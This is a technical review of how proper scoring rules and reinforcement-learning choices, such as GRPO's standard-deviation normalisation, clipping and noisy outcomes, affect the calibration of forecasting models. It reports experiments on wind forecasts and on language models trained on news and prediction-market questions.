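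The pattern was similar for real returns. Martin and colleagues forecast daily returns on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, over 3,560 days from March 2006 to May 2020. Training on the lower-tail score instead of the logarithmic one improved the lower-tail score by 0.072 for a crude model with constant volatility, 0.022 for a model with changing volatility, 0.001 for a more elaborate model that also allowed sudden jumps, and 0.018 for a combination of all three. Results for an index of emerging markets were broadly similar, although training the jump model on the lower-tail score made it slightly worse on that score.

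### From events to quantities

Many forecasts concern quantities, such as tomorrow's wind speed. A forecast of this kind implies a probability for every yes-or-no question about whether the quantity will be at or below some cut-off value $c$. Let $F(c)$ be that probability and let $y$ now be the observed value. The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) adds up the Brier scores for all these questions:

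$$\text{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\bigl(F(c)-\mathbf 1\{y\le c\}\bigr)^2\,dc,$$

where $\mathbf 1\{y\le c\}$ is 1 if the observed value is at or below $c$ and 0 otherwise. Lower is better.

Suppose a forecast gives equal chances to winds of 4, 8 and 12 metres per second, and the wind turns out to be 12. For cut-offs between 4 and 8, the forecast gave a one-third probability that the wind would be at or below the cut-off, which did not happen, and this adds $4\times(1/3)^2=0.44$. For cut-offs between 8 and 12, it gave a two-thirds probability, which adds $4\times(2/3)^2=1.78$ and brings the CRPS to 2.22.

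A trainer who cares mainly about strong winds can multiply the squared term by a weight $u(c)$ that depends on the cut-off. The *threshold-weighted* CRPS sets this weight to 1 above a chosen speed and 0 below it. If that speed is 10 metres per second, only the cut-offs between 10 and 12 contribute to the score in the example, and the score is 0.89. The score is still proper but not strictly proper, because it does not depend on how the forecast distributes probability among speeds below 10.

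In a threshold-weighted CRPS, the weight $u(c)$ determines which events matter, such as winds above 20 metres per second. For each event, the score still uses the Brier rule, whose weight function $w(t)$ is the same at every decision threshold. It therefore does little for someone who takes precautions at a 1% chance of a violent storm. To help that person, a trainer would also have to replace the squared term with a rule that gives more weight to low decision thresholds.

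### Training on strong winds

*Improving Probabilistic Forecasts of Extreme Wind Speeds by Training Statistical Post-Processing Models* (Wessel, Ferro and colleagues, 2025) tested the threshold-weighted CRPS as a training score. The UK Met Office runs its global weather model 18 times from slightly different starting points. The spread of the results indicates how uncertain the forecast is, but the runs share biases that a statistical model can correct. The researchers fitted such models to wind forecasts made 48 hours ahead for 124 British weather stations, training on data from April 2019 to December 2020 and testing on the following 15 months.

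Each statistical model had only eight parameters. It described wind speed with either a normal or a logistic distribution, truncated at zero. The centre of the distribution depended on the average of the 18 runs, its width depended on their spread, and both also depended on the time of year. The researchers divided the stations into four groups with similar winds and fitted a separate model to each group.

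The first attempt was an improper shortcut, adapted from work on rainfall, that multiplies the whole CRPS by a weight that increases with the observed wind speed. On the windiest occasions in the test data, its forecasts had a 26% better CRPS than those from ordinary CRPS training. But the model predicted strong winds far too often, and its Brier score for whether they would occur was 18% worse. Evaluating only the occasions when strong winds occurred hid these false alarms. Multiplying the Brier penalty by seven whenever an event happens has the same problem.

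Training on the threshold-weighted CRPS gave smaller gains. With the cut-off at each station's 80th percentile of wind speed, the threshold-weighted score was about 0.8% better on average than with ordinary training. With the cut-off at the 90th percentile, it was about 1.3% better on average and up to about 2.5% better in the best case. The forecast probabilities of very strong winds also became better calibrated.

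Forecasts of ordinary winds got worse as a result. With the 90th-percentile cut-off, the overall CRPS worsened by 3.64% for the truncated normal curve and 2.85% for the truncated logistic. Across the station groups, the more the forecasts of strong winds improved, the more the overall score worsened, and the relationship was nearly linear. A curve with one centre and one width cannot fit both parts of the distribution perfectly, just as a straight line could not fit all three events.

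The gains also required a lot of data. Training on a single station brought little or no improvement in the threshold-weighted score, and training with the 90th-percentile cut-off required more stations than with the 80th. A model learns less from each observation when its score ignores most of the distribution. The models also did worse near the 99th percentile, where there are few observations.

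Wessel and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the loss for ordinary winds:

- **Adding the scores.** They trained on the ordinary CRPS plus 20 times the threshold-weighted one, so that ordinary winds still counted a little. For the truncated normal curve, this kept nearly all of the gain for strong winds and cut the overall loss from 3.64% to 1.58%.
- **Averaging the forecasts.** They trained one model on each score and averaged the two forecasts. With 60% of the weight on the ordinary model, the average kept most of the gain and avoided most of the loss. A forecaster can change this balance later without retraining, although averaging makes the forecasts more spread out.

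For yes-or-no questions, a close parallel to the first remedy is to add a small constant to a peaked weight function, such as that of Beta(5,15). The model would then get some training signal to correct a forecast of 90% for an event with a 40% chance.

Researchers can use the same scores to train neural networks that generate possible weather outcomes instead of a curve with a known formula. If $X$ and $X'$ are two independent draws from the forecast, the CRPS equals the average of $|X-y|$ minus half the average of $|X-X'|$. Raising every value below the cut-off to the cut-off gives the threshold-weighted version. Waghmare and Ziegel note that researchers already train networks on scores of this type for tasks such as weather post-processing, but rarely on weighted scores. For the wind models, Wessel and colleagues found that training on draws was slower and much less reliable than using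 exact formulas.

Researchers disagree about how much a model can learn about the most extreme outcomes from any proper score. Waghmare and Ziegel cite a proof that, for any distribution, another exists with almost the same expected score but a different pattern of extremes. Wessel and colleagues reply that the two distributions may differ only at values too extreme to observe. In a simulation, they drew 1,000 values from a mixture of a bell curve and a distribution with frequent extremes, then estimated the centre of the bell curve and the frequency of extremes together. With the ordinary CRPS, they estimated the centre well but not the frequency of extremes, and the threshold-weighted CRPS gave the reverse result. The model could match the true distribution exactly, so it didn't have to accept one error to reduce another, but the choice of score still affected what it could learn from limited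 data.

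## How reinforcement learning transmits or erases the weights

A trainer can fit a logistic model by calculating how the score changes with each parameter and adjusting the parameters accordingly. This doesn't work for a language model that reasons before it answers, because its forecast depends on randomly sampled words, and the score can't be differentiated through the sampling. Trainers therefore use reinforcement learning, which makes whole rollouts more or less likely according to their rewards. This method can preserve a scoring rule's weights, but one routine step in a popular algorithm erases them and pushes forecasts toward 0% and 100%.

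### Several rollouts, one outcome

Turtel and colleagues used a version of *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO). The scoring rule first gives each rollout in a group a reward based on the same real-world outcome. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average reward from each rollout's reward to get its *advantage*, and makes the rollout's words more or less likely in proportion to that advantage. The original GRPO also divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards before updating the model.

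Suppose four rollouts forecast 16%, 18%, 22% and 24%. Under any strictly proper rule, the 24% rollout gets the highest reward if the event happens, and the 16% rollout does if it doesn't. A forecast of 20% would never come first, even if 20% is the true probability, so the model can learn the true probability only from the sizes of the advantages. Under the Brier rule, the 24% rollout has an advantage of +0.063 if the event happens and −0.017 if it doesn't. If the event happens one time in five, these average out to roughly zero.

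Sharing an outcome makes the comparison between rollouts fairer, since none gets a luckier draw. But it does not always make the updates less noisy, according to *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026), which studied shared randomness in training agents that use tools.

### Where the weight function enters

Let $p$ be the group's average forecast and $p_i$ the forecast of one rollout. The slope of any smooth proper reward is $w(p)(y-p)$, as in the previous section, so when the rollouts are close together, the advantage is approximately

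$$A_i \approx w(p)\,(y-p)\,(p_i-p).$$

For the 24% rollout under the Brier rule, this gives $2\times0.8\times0.04=0.064$ if the event happens, close to the exact figure.

The update shifts the average forecast toward the rollouts with positive advantages. The size of the shift depends on how spread out the rollouts are, but that spread is the same whichever rule scores them. Apart from this factor, one question pushes the forecast by $w(p)(y-p)$. Averaged over outcomes, with true probability $q$, the push is

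$$w(p)\,(q-p).$$

The expected push on a forecast is zero when the forecast equals the true probability, and the weight function determines how much one question counts relative to another. Suppose a model forecasts 1% when the true probability is 6%, and 45% when it is 50%. If the rollouts have the same spread on both questions, the Brier rule pushes equally hard on both errors, while the logarithmic rule pushes 25 times as hard on the first. In practice, forecasts near 1% usually have a smaller spread than forecasts near 45%. If the spread is equal in log-odds instead, the pushes are proportional to the log-odds slopes in the previous section.

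The choice of rule does not make any single outcome more informative. The push from one question has a standard deviation of $w(p)\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, so its signal-to-noise ratio is

$$\frac{q-p}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}},$$

in which $w$ does not appear. If a model says 15% when the truth is 10%, the average push is only a sixth of its standard deviation. About 144 similar questions would bring the average push to twice its standard error, under any proper rule. A higher weight amplifies the signal and the noise equally.

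Subtracting the group's average reward does not distort the incentives. Because the average includes each rollout's own reward, subtracting it multiplies the expected update by $1-1/K$ for $K$ rollouts, or seven-eighths for a group of eight. *AlphaBet* proves that this factor is exact for groups of any size and questions with any number of outcomes, as long as the rollouts have the same evidence.

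### What dividing by the standard deviation does

If the forecasts in a group have a standard deviation of $s$, their rewards have a standard deviation of about $w(p)\,|y-p|\,s$. Dividing the advantage by this gives

$$\frac{A_i}{\text{standard deviation}} \approx \begin{cases} +(p_i-p)/s & \text{if the event happens}\\ -(p_i-p)/s & \text{if it does not.}\end{cases}$$

The weight function has cancelled, so to a first approximation every proper rule gives the same update. The factor $|y-p|$ has cancelled too, so a surprising outcome moves the forecast no further than an expected one. The push is upward with probability $q$ and downward, by the same amount, with probability $1-q$. On average it is proportional to

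$$q-(1-q)=2q-1.$$

This no longer depends on $p$, so the forecast doesn't stop at the true probability. It keeps rising toward 100% if the event is more likely than not, and keeps falling toward 0% otherwise.

The table shows the exact advantage of the 24% rollout in the earlier group of four.

| Rule | Event happens | Event does not happen | Event happens, after division | Event does not happen, after division |
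|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | +0.063 | −0.017 | +1.25 | −1.31 |
| Logarithmic | +0.195 | −0.051 | +1.22 | −1.28 |

Under both rules, the gain before division is nearly four times the loss, which is about right for an event with a 20% chance. Division makes the gain and the loss almost equal. Because the event happens only one time in five, training then favours lower forecasts even though the group's average is already correct.

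*AlphaBet* describes the problem as a shift in the probability that training aims for. With two outcomes and rollouts close together, its formula simplifies to adding the log-odds of the true probability and the current forecast to get the log-odds of the target. If the true probability is 70% and the model forecasts 50%, the target is 70%. Once the model forecasts 70%, the target is 84%, and once it forecasts 84%, the target is 93%. With three or more outcomes, the shift can also flatten a forecast or move probability from one outcome to another.

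The division can also remove the difference between a proper and an improper reward. One improper reward mentioned earlier multiplies the Brier penalty by seven whenever the event happens. All the rollouts in a group share an outcome, so this multiplies every reward in the group by the same number, and the division cancels it. The model therefore gets the same updates as under the ordinary Brier rule.

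With only two rollouts, all strictly proper rules give the same update. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that dividing by the standard deviation then preserves only the sign of the difference between the two rewards. Every strictly proper rule gives the higher reward to the forecast closer to the outcome, so that sign is always the same. In larger groups with widely scattered forecasts, the choice of rule still affects the update. If rollouts say 1%, 5%, 20% and 60% and the event happens, the 1% rollout gets an advantage of −1.42 under the logarithmic rule and −0.97 under the Brier rule.

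Developers divide by the standard deviation to keep updates at a steady size. The resulting bias toward extreme probabilities does little harm when a model trains on mathematics problems with definite answers, because the true probability that an answer is correct is 0 or 1.

### Evidence of overconfidence

In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) used a logarithmic reward to test GRPO with and without division by the standard deviation. They also tested two algorithms that don't divide by it. RLOO compares each rollout's reward with the average reward of the others, and PPO compares it with a learned prediction of the reward.

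The first experiment used 10,000 simulated questions in 20 categories, each category with its own randomly chosen true probability. The model was a table of adjustable numbers that determined how often it gave each forecast from 1% to 99% in each category. With the division, it learned to answer 1% for every category with a true probability below 50% and 99% for every category above 50%, as the derivation predicts. Without the division, it learned the true probabilities.

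In the second experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to predict the results of real laboratory experiments. For each question, the model had to predict whether suppressing a particular gene would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity in cells. It generated four rollouts per question, and the researchers tested it on genes it had not seen in training.

| Algorithm | Calibration error, simulated | AUC, simulated | Calibration error, genes | AUC, genes |
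|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with division | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

The simulated result is close to what the theory implies. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a model that answers only 1% or 99% has a calibration error of 0.24. Its AUC falls because it gives 55% and 95% events the same forecast. All four algorithms put nearly the same share of forecasts on the correct side of 50%, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

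Bereket and Leskovec give a different explanation of the overconfidence, but it agrees with the derivation. When forecasts cluster above 50%, rewards vary more within the group if the event does not happen than if it does. Dividing by the larger standard deviation then shrinks the penalty for forecasts that were too high. To first order, the ratio of the larger standard deviation to the smaller is $p/(1-p)$, or 2.3 for forecasts near 70%. They found the same pattern in calculations with a Brier reward and conjectured that it holds for strictly proper rules generally, reasoning that such rules are concave. The cancellation of $w$ does not require concavity, so it also applies to non-concave rules such as Beta(5,15).

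Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, found the same problem with real news questions. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model with a Brier reward on 10,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of its forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. For a question about whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event, the model's output described this as extremely unlikely and gave a probability of 0.000. When the researchers removed the division from GRPO, 7.9% of forecasts were in those ranges.

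Extreme forecasts can be right, so these percentages don't measure calibration. Better evidence comes from a version trained without the division, using 110,000 questions, most generated from news. Its calibration error was 0.054 and its Brier score was 0.192, compared with 0.089 and 0.215 for the original model. The market's prices did better on both, at 0.043 and 0.151.

Even without the division, the model trained on 10,000 questions sometimes switched between English and Chinese mid-sentence or wrote gibberish. For the larger run, the researchers added penalties for gibberish, text in other languages and missing explanations, which made such failures less common.

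### Clipping, flooring and rounding

Even without the division, clipping forecasts can make a model train on a different scoring rule from the one its developers chose. Turtel and colleagues clip forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%, so the reward is flat outside that range and the weight there is zero. This removes 0.2% of the Brier rule's weight but an infinite amount of the logarithmic rule's. Suppose all eight rollouts give an event less than a 0.1% chance and it happens. They all receive the lowest possible reward, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the mistake. It can learn from such a question only if at least one rollout gives a forecast above 0.1%.

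Flooring the score is worse than clipping the forecast because, as the earlier example showed, a report of zero can then pay better than an honest one. *AlphaBet* proves this for any belief $\delta$ between zero and its floor of 0.001. The expected rewards for the two reports are

$$\text{honest: } (1-\delta)\ln(1-\delta)+\delta\ln 0.001, \qquad \text{zero: } \delta\ln 0.001.$$

The first term of the honest reward is negative, so reporting zero is better. The floor removes the upward push on the forecast but leaves the downward one. Clipping the forecast removes both, so it creates no incentive to misreport.

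The incentive to report zero extends to beliefs above the floor. A forecaster does best to report zero for any belief below about 0.27%, the point at which reporting zero and reporting the true belief have the same expected score. Each misreport gains very little, but a forecaster can make many of them on questions with many possible outcomes. *AlphaBet*'s training questions had 5.5 possible outcomes on average, often including long shots. The incentive does not affect its main results, because they come from training with the Brier rule, which needs no floor.

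Rounding forecasts also removes weight. Bereket and Leskovec allowed only whole percentages from 1 to 99. A user with a threshold of 0.5% would act on every one of these forecasts, so they cannot help that user choose. Of the weight the logarithmic rule places between 0.1% and 99.9%, about a third lies below 1% or above 99%, compared with about 2% for the Brier rule. Rounding also combines all the thresholds between neighbouring percentages into one. A forecaster choosing between 1% and 2% should switch to 2% when its belief passes 1.44% under the logarithmic rule, or 1.5% under the Brier rule.

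### Unreadable answers and very large penalties

Some rollouts end without a usable probability, and the trainer must assign them a reward. Turtel and colleagues used 0 for the spherical rule, −1 for the Brier and Beta rules, and −8 for the logarithmic rule. Each value is at least as low as the reward for the worst valid forecast, but the penalties differ in severity relative to the ordinary differences in reward between forecasts.

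Suppose seven rollouts say 20%, one is unreadable, and the event does not happen. Each valid rollout has an advantage of 0.12 under the Brier rule and 0.97 under the logarithmic rule. In the earlier group of four, the 24% rollout lost only 0.017 under the Brier rule and 0.051 under the logarithmic rule when the event didn't happen. A model can therefore learn mainly about formatting from a question with a single unreadable answer, especially under the logarithmic rule. Unreadable answers made little difference in this experiment, where they were at most 0.27% of any model's test answers.

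If the penalty for an unreadable answer were only 0.25, that answer would score better than a 10% forecast for an event that happened, which the Brier rule penalizes by 0.81. The algorithm would then reinforce the failure to answer. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues used the full penalty of 1 during training and 0.25 only when evaluating the finished models.

Rules with very large penalties can make training unstable. If seven rollouts give a probability of 20%, one gives 0.1%, and the event happens, the outlier's advantage is −4.64 under the logarithmic rule and −0.31 under the Brier rule. A few such cases can dominate an update based on dozens of questions. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues note that removing the division by the standard deviation makes training more sensitive to outliers, but that the Brier rule limits the danger because its penalty never exceeds 1. With the division, the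 outlier's advantage would be −2.65 under either rule. The division therefore makes updates steadier but discards the information that makes a scoring rule proper.

Many trainers also penalize a model for drifting too far from its original behaviour. Turtel and colleagues left this penalty out because it makes the model trade forecast quality against similarity to that behaviour. With the penalty, the best report is somewhere between the true probability and the original forecast. Where it falls also depends on the scoring rule, because a penalty of a given strength pulls the forecast toward the original most where the rule has little weight.

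### Noisy outcomes and damaged reasoning

Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, report that training with a Brier reward made a model's calibration worse. The model estimated, at each play of an American football game, the probability that the team with the ball would win. They say calibration got worse because the game's result is a noisy target that pulls the forecast toward whatever happened, and because training on the final number made the model's written reasoning incoherent.

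The noise alone should not create a consistent bias, because over enough games the average push, $w(p)(q-p)$, is zero at the true probability. It can still do damage if the updates are large or the data are limited. All the plays in a game share one final result, so a thousand plays from the same few games contain much less information than a thousand separate questions. A model can also memorize results. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues showed their model each question only once, because repeated passes led to severe overfitting.

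Reinforcement learning can also improve calibration. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) describes a forecaster trained by reinforcement learning on about 2,100 questions in a single pass. Its calibration error fell from 0.099 to 0.065 when it was given the market price, and from 0.170 to 0.103 when it was given neither the price nor search results.

To reduce the noise, Singh and colleagues replaced the result of the game with the share of past games won from similar situations. If that share is $r$, the push becomes $w(p)(r-p)$, which no longer depends on the luck of one game. This reward would also prevent the overconfidence caused by dividing by the standard deviation, because every push would be toward $r$. The division would still erase the weights.

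This method needs many comparable past cases, which exist for football but not for most political questions. It also carries over any error in the estimated share. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes a similar trade-off in which rewards based on market prices are less noisy than rewards based on outcomes but can be biased.

GRPO normally gives every word in a rollout the same advantage, so a lucky forecast reinforces whatever argument came before it. To protect the reasoning from this, Singh and colleagues either had the model answer without reasoning or excluded the reasoning from the updates. A 7-billion-parameter model that answered directly became as well calibrated as the betting market and better calibrated than a leading model without special training. Its Brier score only matched those of the leading model and a simple statistical table, and the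 market scored slightly better. Singh and colleagues attribute the market's advantage to live information about the game that the others lacked.

A model that answers without reasoning may not need reinforcement learning. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow Decision Models*, describe a classifier that outputs probabilities without writing any text, so they can differentiate the scoring rule directly. They note that this leads to the same optimum as reinforcement learning, but without the variance of its updates. Differentiating directly removes the noise from sampling rollouts, but not the noise from the outcomes.

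## What happened when language models were trained on different rules

Turtel and colleagues published the most direct test of the theory in August 2026. They trained five copies of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on 7,076 resolved news questions and tested them on 965 others. Each copy trained for 200 steps with eight rollouts per question. The copies differed only in their reward, which was the logarithmic, Brier, spherical, Beta(2,8) or Beta(8,8) rule.

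### Five copies of one model

Each copy answered every test question five times, and the table averages over all 4,825 forecasts. Output length is in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Training rule | Brier score (lower is better) | Logarithmic score (higher is better) | Calibration error | AUC | Output length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.1861 | −0.5585 | 0.110 | 0.725 | 663 |
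| Logarithmic | 0.1653 | −0.5132 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | −0.5185 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | −0.5273 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | −0.5223 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | −0.5536 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 2,692 |

Training helped under every rule. The researchers resampled the test questions many times with replacement to check that the improvements did not depend on a lucky set of questions. The 99% confidence interval for the improvement in Brier score excluded zero for four of the copies. For the copy trained with Beta(8,8), only the 95% interval excluded zero, running from 0.0013 to 0.0258.

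Those intervals compare each copy with the original model, not with the other copies. The copies differ much less from each other than from the original. Brier training improved the Brier score by 0.0213, while the four best copies' scores are within 0.0032 of one another. Calibration varies more, and the Beta(8,8) copy is hardly better calibrated than the original model.

### Was each model best at its own rule?

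If training had found the best attainable version of the model under each rule, the copy trained on each rule would score better under that rule than the other copies, apart from luck with the test questions. This can be checked because the researchers scored every copy under all five rules. They repeated the scoring with one forecast per question and with the median of five.

| Rule | Score of the copy trained on it | Best score of the five copies | Its rank, all forecasts | Its rank, one forecast | Its rank, median of five |
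|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | −0.5132 | −0.5132 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.1648 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Spherical | 0.8144 | 0.8177 (Brier copy) | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1003 | 0.0993 (logarithmic copy) | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1113 | 0.1078 (Brier copy) | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Higher is better for the logarithmic and spherical scores, and lower is better for the rest. With all forecasts included, only the logarithmic and Brier copies score best on the rules they were trained on. With one forecast per question, the spherical and Beta(2,8) copies score best on their own rules, while the logarithmic and Brier copies come third on theirs. With the median of five forecasts, the Brier copy scores best under all five rules. Most of these rankings are therefore too close to support a conclusion.

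The exception is the copy trained on Beta(8,8), which came last of the five every time they were scored with that rule. A copy trained on a different rule made better decisions for the users that Beta(8,8) favours. Training must have fallen well short of what the model could have learned, because a trade-off between users can't explain this result. It should have made the Beta(8,8) copy better for those users at the expense of others.

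### Why training may have fallen short

Vanishing gradients are a likely cause of the Beta(8,8) result, because the rule puts so little weight on low thresholds. When all eight rollouts forecast around 10%, their rewards are almost identical and the model learns practically nothing from the question. Only 28.5% of the test questions resolved yes, so a good forecaster would often forecast in that range. The copy trained with Beta(8,8) effectively trained on fewer questions than the others.

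The shared settings may have made this worse. The rewards have different scales, but the researchers used the same learning rate and number of steps for every rule. Beta(8,8) might have done better with a longer run or a different learning rate, so the experiment doesn't show how well each rule performs when training is tuned for it.

The main concern with the other four copies is that their differences could be due to chance, since each rule had only one training run in this comparison. Comparing the spherical and Brier copies shows roughly how much chance matters. The two rules have the same total weight, and their weights never differ by more than a factor of two at any threshold, so in theory they should produce similar models. Yet the spherical copy wrote a third as much as the Brier copy, and its AUC was 0.016 lower. The AUC gap between the logarithmic and Brier copies was only 0.010,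 even though their rules differ far more.

Other training runs show similar instability. In Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL*, a public recipe for training forecasters on the Brier rule, one model's Brier score on a fixed set of validation questions got worse between steps 16 and 48, then improved by 0.036 by step 64. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* describes a simulation in which a small model learned probabilities from single random outcomes. Of two runs that differed only in those outcomes, one came close to the results of training on the true probabilities, and the other was closer to the results of training with no useful feedback. The simulation divided rewards by their standard deviation, which may have added to the instability.

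The effect of reasoning length is harder to separate from the effect of the rule. The Beta(8,8) copy wrote more than seven times as much as the spherical copy, although none of the rules rewards length. If a model gets more out of the news articles by reasoning longer, a rule could seem better only because its run happened to drift toward longer answers. Length alone doesn't predict the results here, though, since the worst of the five copies wrote the longest answers. In the Thinking Machines recipe, GLM-5.3 wrote about 100 tokens per forecast and Qwen3.8-27B about 600, and GLM-5.3 ended with the better Brier score (0.153 against 0.171). A cleaner test would hold output length fixed across the rules.

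### Bias, information and noise

Two models can have the same Brier score for different reasons, so the researchers split each copy's improvement into three parts. They used a statistical model that Ville Satopää, Philip Tetlock and two co-authors published in 2021. Satopää and Tetlock also worked on the five-rule experiment.

The model sums up everything that bears on an event in one number, $Z^*$, with a variance of 1. The event happens if $Z^*$ is above zero. The forecaster sees only an imperfect signal, $Z$, which has three properties:

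- **Bias**, $\mu$, is the average amount by which the signal is too high or too low.
- **Information**, $\gamma$, is the covariance between the signal and $Z^*$. It is 0 for a forecaster who knows nothing useful and 1 for one who knows everything.
- **Noise**, $\delta$, is the part of the signal's variance that has nothing to do with $Z^*$.

The forecaster treats the signal as free of bias and noise, and reports

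$$p=\Phi\!\left(\frac{Z}{\sqrt{1-\gamma}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ converts a number to a probability using the bell curve. Suppose half of all events happen. A forecaster with information of 0.5 and no bias or noise has an expected Brier score of 0.167. Raising its information to 0.7 improves the score to 0.127. Adding noise of 0.5 instead worsens it to 0.232, partly because noise obscures which events are likelier and partly because the forecaster mistakes it for evidence and becomes overconfident.

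The next table shows how much each part contributed to the improvement, as a percentage of the original model's Brier score. A negative figure means the copy got worse in that respect.

| Training rule | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 6.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Brier | 5.8 | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| Spherical | 6.4 | 2.2 | −0.4 |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.6 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.7 | 3.7 | −1.6 |

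Most of the improvement came from correcting a systematic bias, and all the rules except Beta(8,8) did this about equally well. The copies differ more in the other two columns, information and noise. Brier training gained the most information, just ahead of Beta(8,8), and logarithmic training reduced noise the most. In each comparison with another copy, the researchers put the probability that the logarithmic copy was less noisy close to 1. That probability applies only to these copies and doesn't account for how another training run might have turned out.

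The two copies with the largest gains in information also wrote the longest answers, so reasoning length could partly explain their gains. It can't be the whole explanation, because the Beta(8,8) copy wrote two and a half times as much as the Brier copy without gaining more information.

Someone who acts on a single forecast benefits from low noise, while someone who can ask the model several times can average some of the noise away and would care more about information. Taking the median of five forecasts improved the Brier copy's score by 0.0038 and the logarithmic copy's by 0.0026, the largest and smallest gains among the five copies. The Beta(8,8) copy, the noisiest by this measure, gained only 0.0030, probably because a median can't remove errors that all five forecasts share.

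### Three runs of logarithmic and Brier training

The researchers repeated the logarithmic and Brier conditions with three random seeds each. A seed determines the random choices made during training.

| Training rule and seed | Brier score | Logarithmic score | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic, 1 | 0.1638 | −0.5096 | 0.034 | 0.743 |
| Logarithmic, 2 | 0.1644 | −0.5099 | 0.031 | 0.740 |
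| Logarithmic, 3 | 0.1670 | −0.5184 | 0.063 | 0.735 |
| **Logarithmic, average** | **0.1651** | **−0.5126** | **0.043** | **0.740** |
| Brier, 1 | 0.1682 | −0.5263 | 0.073 | 0.733 |
| Brier, 2 | 0.1669 | −0.5268 | 0.059 | 0.733 |
| Brier, 3 | 0.1635 | −0.5195 | 0.065 | 0.752 |
| **Brier, average** | **0.1662** | **−0.5242** | **0.066** | **0.740** |

The Brier-trained copy no longer discriminated better; the average AUCs were equal to four decimal places. Logarithmic training gave an average Brier score that was better by 0.0011, but the best and worst Brier-trained runs differed by 0.0047, so neither rule has shown an advantage on the Brier score.

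The logarithmic score gives clearer evidence for the theory. On that score, all three runs trained on the logarithmic rule beat all three trained on Brier. If the rule made no difference, this would happen by chance one time in 20. Calibration also supports the theory, but less consistently, because one logarithmic run was worse calibrated than the best Brier run.

The decomposition still showed differences between the two rules. Compared with logarithmic training, Brier training gained 2.5 percentage points from more information but lost 2.3 to more noise and 1.2 to more bias. The researchers give all three differences a probability above 99.9% and consider the contrast robust.

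More information would normally mean a higher AUC, but the average AUCs were identical. One possible explanation is that the Brier-trained models just made more extreme forecasts. In this statistical model, moving every forecast further from 50% counts as more information and more noise, even if the order of the forecasts stays the same. For example, if a noise-free forecaster with information of 0.4 stretches its forecasts so that 20% becomes about 12% and 80% becomes about 88%, its measured information rises to 0.5 and its noise to 0.125. Its AUC doesn't change, and if half of all events happen, its expected Brier score worsens from 0.185 to 0.187.

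This explanation would fit both the worse calibration of the Brier-trained models and the theory, since the logarithmic rule penalizes bold mistakes much more heavily than the Brier rule does. If it is right, a developer could remove much of the difference after training by pulling the bolder model's forecasts back toward 50%. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* recommends a related experiment that compares training on a proper score to a separate recalibration step, using the same data, model and computing budget for both.

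### What Murphy curves would add

The researchers published calibration curves and the distribution of each copy's forecasts, but no Murphy curves. Each of the five scores they calculated is a weighted average of a copy's Murphy curve, so together the scores give some idea of its shape. In the single-run comparison, the Brier copy did better than the logarithmic copy under Beta(8,8), which emphasizes thresholds near 50% (0.1078 against 0.1093). The logarithmic copy did better under the logarithmic rule, which emphasizes the ends of the scale, and very slightly better under Beta(2,8) (0.0993 against 0.0996). This suggests that the two curves cross, with Brier training better in the middle and logarithmic training better near the ends, as expected from the weights.

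Averages can't show where the curves cross or how large the gap is for a particular user. The drug reviewer with a 1% threshold, for example, learns little from a logarithmic score that also counts thresholds of 30% and 99%. A Murphy diagram needs only the forecasts and outcomes, so the researchers could draw one without further training. Curves for all six runs in the three-seed comparison would be the most useful, because they would show whether the crossing appears in the same place each time. With only 965 questions, the evidence at a 1% threshold would still be weak.

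### A second comparison, with search and several outcomes

*AlphaBet* also compares logarithmic and Brier rewards. The model, GLM-4.5-Air, has 106 billion parameters and searched a dated news archive for evidence. It trained on 1,028 Polymarket events, forecasting each at several dates, with 16 rollouts per forecast date. Most events had more than two possible outcomes. The Brier score here sums the squared errors over all outcomes, so it runs from 0 to 2. Spreading the probability evenly over the outcomes scores 0.771 on average.

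The researchers trained four versions of the model, using each of the two rewards with and without dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. After 39 training steps, they tested all four on 230 later events, with 3,188 forecasts per version.

| Reward | Divided by standard deviation? | Brier score (lower is better) | Logarithmic score (higher is better) | Unreadable forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
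| Brier | No | 0.673 | −1.515 | 3 |
| Logarithmic | No | 0.687 | −1.542 | 13 |
| Brier | Yes | 0.763 | −2.005 | 121 |
| Logarithmic | Yes | 0.779 | −2.127 | 10 |

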